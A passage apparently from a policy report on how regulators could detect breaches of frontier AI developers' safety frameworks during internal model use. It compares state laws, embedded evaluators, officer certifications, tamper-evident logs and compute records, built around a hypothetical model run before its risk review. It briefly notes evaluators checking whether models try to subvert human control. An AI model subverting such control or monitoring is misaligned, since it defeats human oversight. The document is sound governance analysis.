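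The Morton Salt test does not require a subpoena to name a model, so the Attorney General could also ask a developer for a list of every model its staff use. Such a request would be harder to justify under Article 91, which refers to the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A company could argue that each request must be about a particular model that the act already covers.

The law therefore offers more ways around this circular problem than Kwon and Casper suggest. However, registers and reports cannot confirm that a company's answers are true. If a company leaves a model off its list, the list still looks complete. Kwon and Casper propose that companies keep auditable records of changes to their systems and that regulators get periodic access to inspect them. They point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

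A duty to report has some value even if no one verifies the reports, because some people who would skip a review would not lie to a regulator about it. Under today's laws, a manager who skips a review can often just keep quiet. If the company has to report when each model started work, someone must either disclose the problem or give a false answer, which is a further violation.

### What the powers would find in the running example

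To prove the breach in the running example, the state needs the date the model started work on the cluster and the date the head of safety signed the review. The first is in the cluster's job records, if the company kept them, and the second is on the review. A subpoena for the job records and the review would probably be enough, but nothing would prompt the Attorney General to send one.

New York's register would show only who owns the company. If the new office required a start date for each internal model, the company would have to report a date three weeks before its own review of the model. But the managers who fill in the form may not know what the team did, and could honestly give the planned start date instead. Officials might learn more by asking whether any model had worked unattended before its review, because the company's lawyers would have to ask the engineers before they could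 answer safely.

Testing the model under Article 92 would show whether it can run experiments overnight without help, but not whether it did so in those three weeks. Questioning the engineers would be quicker. Article 75a lets officials do that during an inspection, but only in a case about an AI system and only at premises in the EU. This team and its cluster are in California, where SB 53 gives no state official a similar power.

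## Independent audits and resident assessors

Even where officials cannot enter a developer's offices, a state can require the company to hire outsiders to check its work, or the company can invite them in. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed voluntarily to let staff from evaluation groups work inside their companies. These outsiders can learn things that others can't, such as the day a model went into use. That helps enforcement only if their job includes looking for breaches and the company can't keep their findings from a regulator.

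### What an auditor checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to non-public information. An audit therefore needs a standard, such as a law or the company's own framework, and ends with a conclusion about whether the company complied with it.

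A government inspector may ask the same questions but has legal authority to require answers. A model evaluation tests the model rather than the company, so a model could do well even if the company had skipped every review it promised. A consultant answers the client's questions, and the client usually decides who reads the report.

People often confuse these roles. In an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

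Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model reveals little about internal use. Some of the most severe risks may arise while staff use a model, long before its release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere a model runs.

In the running example, an auditor would start with a complete list of the models that staff use, including those with no public name. The auditor would then compare the signed risk review for each model with records of when the model first ran and with what permissions. This comparison would show that a model whose review was signed on 24 March began running experiments on 3 March. The engineers could tell the auditor whether anyone was watching overnight and whether the jobs were tests or real work.

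Brundage and colleagues would give auditors governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Those figures would help an auditor check the list of models, because a model missing from the list still uses computing power.

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit must cover the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a client note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. The act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the audit would cover any promise about internal use in that framework.

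According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois act requires the auditor to be an independent third party with demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety, and sets requirements for access to information. But the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy.

Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have developed such standards for company finances over decades, but AI has nothing similar. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what resident evaluators should see or how they should report it. The first Illinois auditors may have to work out much of this themselves.

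The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. If the developer has not, the auditor must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. As Levi and colleagues describe the rule, an auditor who finds substantial compliance need not list the lapses. In the running example, the breach involved one team and one model, and every other team may have followed the rules. An auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance and leave the three weeks out of the report.

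The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Levi and colleagues don't make clear whether those officials get the full report or the redacted one. This matters because a company might redact the dates that prove a breach. A redacted report could still help other states. If a late review appeared in it, California's Attorney General could subpoena the underlying records and bring a case under SB 53.

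A yearly audit is also slow. If the breach happened early in the audit year, the state might not hear of it for a year or more.

### The level of audit that would catch the running example

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while those at the higher levels examine the whole organization.

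| Level | What it involves | Would it catch the running example? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; heavier reliance on the company's information | Probably not; the auditor would see a signed review |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and company-wide risks | Probably, if the auditor compares start dates with signatures |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions taken for granted; not yet feasible | Very likely, perhaps even with incomplete records |
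| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | Yes, even if staff tried to hide it |

The last column is an inference from how the levels are described by Brundage and colleagues, who do not discuss this case. It assumes the team was careless and did not try to hide what it had done. If the engineers had deleted job records or run the model under another name, an AAL-2 auditor might miss the breach.

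Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also argue that audit findings should expire when the conditions behind them change, and that major changes should trigger a new review. That would help audits cover models that a company keeps training after the auditor leaves.

Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could gain work from an audit requirement. The proposal may still be sound, but someone with no stake in the audit market should also help decide how much auditing is enough.

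### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company says it lets outsiders study information relevant to safety and publish their conclusions because it cannot publish all of that information itself.

The team's six members have company hardware, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to a Japanese news account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), they do not get customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, details of model architecture, among other things. These limits would not normally stop the team from finding a late signature, though they might if the company's lawyers had handled the matter.

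METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what information falls into them. METR can state publicly what access it received and, according to 春夏冬, whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic gave the company more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards. After reading the private version of the company's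 report, they also judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public version implied.

METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August and October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also used the dates on which models became available to most employees. Those dates are close to what an auditor would need in the running example, but a single team may start using a model before most employees can.

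METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is close to an audit finding because METR compared the company's internal situation with a standard the company had set for itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed, however, that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, calling it commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

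METR did this research under older terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The new categories may be narrower, but Anthropic still makes the final decision about what they cover.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but the point about authority still holds because the team works under a contract that no law obliges Anthropic to renew. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks can't opt out of having examiners.

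### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments differ considerably.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert human control during internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks much like contract work, and it is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

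Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests of model alignment in a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

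Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce reports its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish results about a model while OpenAI uses it only internally. If Transluce noticed something like the running example, it could tell the committee but could not publish those results.

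Apollo Research's terms would create a different problem by restricting what it could publish. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If an engineer told the team over lunch that a model had been running unattended, Apollo Research could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo Research could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also means the team would need records even when employees are candid.

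All four assessors are mainly examining how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitoring work. None of their assignments centers on breaches of procedure, such as a team failing to get a required signature, which could happen even if the model behaved perfectly.

### The White House accord and California's AB 1

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. When Anthropic announced METR's access, it mentioned that it had signed the accord.

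Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts that, a company could satisfy the accord without anyone checking whether it followed its safety framework.

| Arrangement | Redactions | Delay | Ending the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, within set categories that it interprets | Anthropic cannot veto publication | No law obliges Anthropic to continue |
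| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI may request them for confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay | The pilots are temporary: six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Auditors under the accord | Depends on each contract | Depends on each contract | The commitment is voluntary |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | The developer redacts the public copy | The developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report | The developer breaks the law if it has no audit |

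California may go further. On 7 December, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would revise SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement", and reports that the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor.

If the law provided for evaluators, their presence would depend less on a company's goodwill. Their value in overseeing internal use would depend on whether they could demand dated usage records and report a breach to the Attorney General without the company editing the report first. The legislature may change the bill's terms before it votes.

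### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many factories to submit yearly pollution audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

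The two-year experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors. The new system also led factories to reduce their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average.

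The results make Illinois's choice to let developers hire their own auditors look risky. The state could adopt central payment fairly easily, because it can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act, and lawmakers could extend those fees to pay for audits.

Random assignment would be harder, because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Few groups can assess a frontier developer, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The work is also slow. 春夏冬 reports that when the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological section of one Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. A lottery among three or four qualified groups would still stop a company from picking the most lenient one, but a group with staff inside a developer might have to decline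 to audit it.

The need for access can also compromise an auditor's independence. METR relies on donations, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but both still need companies to grant them access. An assessor who expects to ask for more access next year may hesitate to embarrass the company that grants it. A legal right of access would remove that pressure in a way that paying auditors from a central fund would not.

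Other arrangements directly recreate the Gujarat problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

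Such a body could copy Gujarat's repeat checks even with few auditors if it concentrated on facts. Deciding whether a company's monitoring is good enough takes scarce experts and a lot of time, and two competent teams might disagree. Comparing a sample of start dates with signatures takes much less expertise. An auditor who knew that someone might repeat the comparison would have a good reason to report the three-week gap.

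## Self-certification and statements signed by officers

An auditor tests a company's account of itself against its records. A state can also make the company legally answerable for that account. This requires few staff and no access to the company's systems. The company's legal risk depends on the kind of document. In a report, the company gives information, such as how it assessed a model and what it found. In a certification, it declares that it has met a legal duty. In an officer's attestation, a named executive makes that declaration and may personally face a fine or prison if it is false.

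### What a signature can do

A signed statement of compliance does not show whether the company complied. In the running example, a certificate that the company followed its framework from January to March would read the same whether or not a team had let a new model run experiments before the model's risk review.

The certificate turns the hidden breach into a false statement, but the false statement is easier to prove than the breach only if it is specific. If the company certifies that it "complied with its framework", the state's lawyers must still prove the breach itself, and then overcome any defense the law allows for honest mistakes. Suppose instead the company certifies that no new model ran unattended on its cluster before the date on the model's risk review. If the review is dated 24 March, a job record showing the model running overnight on 3 March would be strong evidence that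 the certificate is false. The company would also find it harder to dispute what its framework meant, because it has put its own reading in writing.

Signing can also lead a company to check its own conduct, because an executive who will take the blame for a false certificate has a reason to find out which models ran that quarter and who approved them. This is probably the more useful effect in the running example, where neither the managers nor the state knew about the shortcut. The check would come too late to stop the shortcut during those three weeks, but it might deter the next team from doing the same.

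### What the AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, but it does not require anyone to certify compliance. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely believed that every review was on time, but never checked, might still fail the second condition. The act does not specify whose good faith counts when a team knows the truth and the person making the statement does not.

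The act's penalties for false statements apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Lawmakers added the exemption to win over opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it alongside changes that removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Some protection is sensible. Without it, a company could be fined for publishing an honest risk estimate that turned out to be wrong, and companies would publish fewer estimates. The case for protecting a statement about when a model started work is weaker, since the company can look that up.

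For internal use, the larger gap is that a company can say nothing about whether it complied. Its transparency report must summarize the steps it took to follow its framework, but that report is due only when it releases a model, and the internal-use summaries cover only risk assessments. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, OpenAI chose to respond and said it was "confident" that it complied. The ban probably covers a statement like that, though OpenAI could argue that the loose wording of its framework made its confidence reasonable. OpenAI also faces claims under older laws against deceiving consumers.

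The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's ban and its exemption, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The list of what goes in the state's registration statement does not include compliance. However, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a company that fails to correct false information in the statement can owe $1,000 a day.

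Illinois has the same ban with a good-faith exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's text delays the framework duty until 2028 but does not delay the ban. A company could therefore arguably break Illinois law in 2027 by lying about a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to follow. The act requires a signature only from the lead auditor, not from the senior staff responsible for compliance, though the auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers those staff.

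Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should allocate responsibility for systemic risk among their managers, but no executive has to attest to compliance. A company is responsible for a misleading answer to a formal request from the European Commission, even if its lawyers sent the answer.

New York could probably go further without a new statute by requiring a yearly certificate of compliance, which its AI office's power to add reporting rules arguably covers. Personal penalties for whoever signs it would probably need legislation. In May, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), that would instead require a yearly report from an outside verifier. The report would state whether anything the developer had told the public or officials about its compliance was inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

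### The signed statement in SB 1047

*SB 1047*, which the California Legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the developer releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so the requirement would have covered internal use.

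The signatory also had to describe how they had checked, including the materials they reviewed, any tests done to support the statement and contact details for any outsiders they relied on. In the running example, the model began work on 3 March, so the statement would have been due by 2 April. By then the company had a signed review, and an officer who had looked only at that review might have signed in good conscience. But the Attorney General could have seen from the statement that the officer had not looked at the cluster's records.

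After the first statement, the bill required yearly ones only while a model was in commercial or public use, so a developer that kept a model inside the company would have filed just one. A developer that had filed a statement for a model also didn't need a new one for models derived from it, so a team could have kept training a model for months under the first signature. An earlier draft before the California Legislature put the certification under penalty of perjury, but the later version dropped this.

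Companies write their own frameworks under SB 53, and making executives personally liable for certifying compliance would give them a stronger reason to have lawyers remove every promise the company could clearly break. SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring developers to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. If California added a signature requirement to SB 53 without a similar rule, executives might be able to certify compliance truthfully because their frameworks promise very little.

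### Sarbanes-Oxley and New York's cybersecurity certificate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They must state that they have evaluated some of these controls and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

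Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the act's requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was willful.

The part about controls would suit internal AI use best. An executive cannot personally follow every job on a research cluster, but can check whether the cluster blocks jobs from a model that has no recorded review. If someone had certified that such a block existed and worked, the team in the running example could not easily have started early.

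New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's AI office, has required banks, insurers and other licensed firms to certify their compliance with its cybersecurity regulation each year since 2018. Since a 2023 amendment, the firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. They must certify that the firm materially complied during the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. If it did not, they must also identify the requirements it missed and set out a timetable for meeting them. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

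National Securities Corporation, a brokerage licensed to sell insurance in New York, certified that it had complied in 2019. The department found that the firm had not fully introduced either multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) or an approved equivalent. It also found four cybersecurity incidents between 2018 and 2020, two of them unreported. In April 2021 National Securities agreed to pay $3 million for these violations and the false certification. The certification gave the department another violation to charge, but it was the incidents that exposed the firm's weak security. If an AI developer skips a risk review, there may never be an incident that prompts an investigation.

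| Rule | Regular statement of compliance | Who signs | Personal penalty in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | No one | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | No one | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | None from the company; yearly audit from 2028 | Lead auditor | None |
| EU Code of Practice | None | No officer | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Within 30 days of first use, then yearly while in commercial or public use | Chief technology officer or above | Perjury in an early draft, later dropped |
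| Sarbanes-Oxley | Every quarter and year, on financial reports | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
| New York cybersecurity regulation | Yearly certificate or admission of noncompliance | Highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer | None |

### Evidence that certification changes conduct

*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) compares company accounts from before and after the act required executives to certify them. Afterwards, companies made less use of discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' judgment, and recognized losses more quickly than gains. Both changes suggest more cautious accounting. But the certification requirement began around the same time as the act's other provisions and the collapse of Enron's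 auditor, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of certification.

Some of the misconduct may also have changed form. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that managers manipulated accruals less after 2002 but did more to raise profits through business decisions, such as cutting research spending. These decisions can mislead investors without making any figure in the accounts false. An AI developer could similarly call a new model an update, so that the promised review no longer applied and the certificate stayed true.

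*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies' commitments to police themselves lead to better compliance. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of the facilities had made such commitments under a federal policy that waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

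Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

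These results are discouraging for rules on internal AI use, because the law requires large developers to adopt frameworks but no official regularly checks what they do internally. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reports Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". The Midas Project has done this for OpenAI's published documents, but it cannot see what happens inside a research cluster. The study was observational, concerned air pollution, and tested companies' commitments rather than executives' signatures. It is still a good reason to doubt that a certificate would do much at a company nobody inspects.

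### When officers rely on other people's signatures

A chief executive cannot check every model. When companies certify their accounts, they often have lower managers sign first. Critics object that this protects the chief executive without telling them anything. The objection holds for vaguely worded certificates. Suppose that in early April the company in the running example asks each team leader to confirm that every model in use has a signed risk review. The leader of the late team can truthfully answer yes, because the head of safety signed the review on 24 March. The head of research relies on that answer and signs, and then the chief executive signs too. The breach remains hidden even though nobody has lied.

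The result changes if the form requires the date each model first ran unattended and the date the head of safety signed its review. The team leader must then either report that the model ran unattended on 3 March, before the head of safety signed the review on 24 March, or sign a form with a false date. If the leader lies and investigators later find the discrepancy, they will know whom to question.

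Even so, the chief executive would probably escape punishment. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but he said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge makes it safer for an executive to remain unaware of violations.

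SB 53 is stricter on this point, on paper, because it requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere. If the company had said publicly that it followed its framework, it would argue that relying on its managers' signatures was reasonable. The state could reply that anyone preparing the statement could have checked the team leader's date against the cluster's job records in a few minutes. That reply would be much weaker if the company had not kept those records.

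## Logs and computing records as evidence

In the running example, proving the breach depends on the company's own records of one night in March, whether the state relies on a subpoena, an auditor or an officer's false certificate. Usage logs show which account made a request, what the request was and which commands the model then ran. Job records come from the scheduler, the program that assigns work to a cluster's machines, and give each job's start, end, owner and number of chips. Physical measures such as power draw show how hard the chips worked, regardless of what the software recorded.

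| Record | What it can prove about internal use | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Which account used which model, for what task, and whether a person approved each step | The developer | As long as the developer chooses |
| Job records | When a job ran, on how many chips and under whose account | The developer; a cloud provider may hold some of them if it rents out the chips | From an hour to indefinitely, depending on the software's settings |
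| Cloud bills | How much computing the developer paid for | The cloud provider and the developer | Usually years, for tax and accounting reasons |
| Power and other physical readings | That the chips were busy, and often whether they were training a model | Whoever runs the data center, unless a regulator installs its own meter | Only as long as someone decides to store them |

Companies mostly decide how long to keep these records. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, but it sets no period for logs. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that category leaves out machine-learning experiments. How long a record lasts can therefore depend on software settings. Slurm, a common scheduler, keeps its accounting records until an administrator sets it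 to delete them, while Kubernetes, another program that runs jobs on clusters, deletes its event records after an hour by default. A company that expects a lawsuit has a separate duty to preserve evidence, but a breach that nobody has noticed does not trigger that duty.

Short retention periods for logs would do the most harm when a company keeps a model internal for a long time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a developer deleted its logs after 30 days, those from the first 12 days of a six-week period would be gone by the time it announced the model.

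Companies may never have logged some internal use of their models. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay based on public materials, argues that outsiders should assume a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says otherwise. The essay calls for companies, at a minimum, to log all internal use of frontier models, analyze the logs and follow up on anything worrying. Records of computing jobs are more likely to exist, because a company needs them to allocate expensive chips.

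### The running example in the records

The new model leaves two kinds of traces on the cluster, some from running there itself and some from the other programs it launches. If the company kept everything, an investigator might find entries like these.

| Time | Record | Entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 22:10 | Job record | A job loads the new model on 8 chips | The model is running |
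| 3 March, 22:40 | Usage log | An engineer gives the model a list of experiments to complete | This is real work, not a test of the model |
| 3 March, 23:05 | Job record | The model's account starts an experiment on 64 chips | The model has launched its first job |
| 3 March, 23:05, to 4 March, 07:30 | Usage log | The model runs dozens of commands, and no person approves any of them | The model was probably unattended |
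| 24 March, 16:20 | Signing software | The head of safety signs the risk review | The review came three weeks late |

The start date is the easiest fact to prove. Whether the work ran unattended is harder to prove, because an engineer could have watched it on a screen at home without approving anything. Records of who logged in overnight would help, but the state would probably also need the engineers' testimony. Proof of when the review was signed depends on how the company handles documents. A date that someone typed on the review proves little, but an outside signing service would have its own record of the time.

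Suppose the team had used a copy of the model that was not in the company's register of models. The job record might then contain a file location instead of a model name, and an auditor comparing the register with the job records would find no match. The auditor could still identify the copy if the cluster recorded a digital fingerprint of each file it loaded.

An unlabeled job causes a different problem. If the model had worked through an engineer's account and nobody had filled in the project field, the entry would show only that an engineer used 64 chips overnight, which is ordinary on a research cluster. Only the usage log would connect that job to the new model. Either gap can occur without bad intent, since busy engineers copy files and leave fields blank.

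A log that correctly names the model may not be enough evidence of how it was used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts a model as internally deployed even if customers can also use it, so a useful record would also include the exact version and its permissions.

### Making a company's records credible to outsiders

An investigator who receives a log from the company under investigation has to consider whether anyone has changed it. In regulated fields such as clinical trials and financial compliance, officials expect to inspect records months or years later. Yet most audit trails in these fields are ordinary application logs and improvised database tables, according to *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025).

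One remedy is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or remove them. It protects against a manager who wants to alter or delete records later, but not against a company whose administrators control the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an operator who runs such a log alone.

A cryptographic hash reduces that need for trust. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a different string. Each morning the company could compute the hash of the previous day's log and send it to an outside body, which would record when it arrived. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the log's contents. If the state later obtained the log for 3 March, it could compute its hash and compare it with the one the outside body received on 4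 March. A match would mean that nobody had edited the log since then.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that secure audit logs predate current AI systems. A published standard, RFC 3161, already covers trusted timestamps, and web browsers rely on public append-only logs to check websites' certificates.

A timestamped hash proves that a document existed by a certain time, but it doesn't prove that the document did not exist earlier. This is not a problem for the job record, because the state needs to show that the model was at work by 3 March. The hash is less useful for the review, because the state needs to show that nobody had signed it by that date, and a timestamp from 24 March doesn't rule out an earlier signature. A rule could solve this by treating a review as valid only from the moment the company lodges its hash.

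The other limit is completeness. If a job never entered the log, the log's hash will match perfectly.

Cloud bills can reveal some entries missing from a developer's job records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's jobs from cluster records and compare the total with the accelerator-hours they billed (one accelerator-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). An auditor could make the same comparison for a developer. If the job records added up to much less than the hours billed, the developer would have to explain the difference.

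This check would catch a large omission, but not one as small as that in the running example. The team's experiment, which runs on 64 chips for eight hours a night over 21 nights, uses 10,752 accelerator-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips has about 14.9 million accelerator-hours available in March, so the experiment would use about 0.07% of them. Failed jobs and idle time could easily account for a difference that small. A developer that rents a whole cluster at a fixed price also pays the same amount whether or not the chips are working.

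### Why computing totals say little about purpose

The chip-export proposal estimates a job's computing by multiplying the chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed it achieved, the number of seconds it ran and the number of chips. Suppose each of the 64 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that. Together they perform about 7.4 × 10^20 operations in an eight-hour night and about 1.5 × 10^22 over 21 nights.

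That total would be the same if the chips had spent those nights testing the model's safeguards or answering customers' questions. It is about 1/6,500 of the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, which counts only training. Internal use is mostly inference, the computing a model does when people use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

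*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers track how they divide their total computing among training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. A shift toward internal inference, for example, could suggest that AI is doing more of the research. According to the paper, companies should have good data on quantities because chips cost so much, and the main difficulty is deciding which category each use belongs to.

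### What power draw and chip readings can classify

Researchers have tried to tell from the hardware what type of work a chip is doing, without reading prompts or code. Training and inference leave different traces because a chip in training also computes and applies corrections to the model's weights, which changes how much power it draws.

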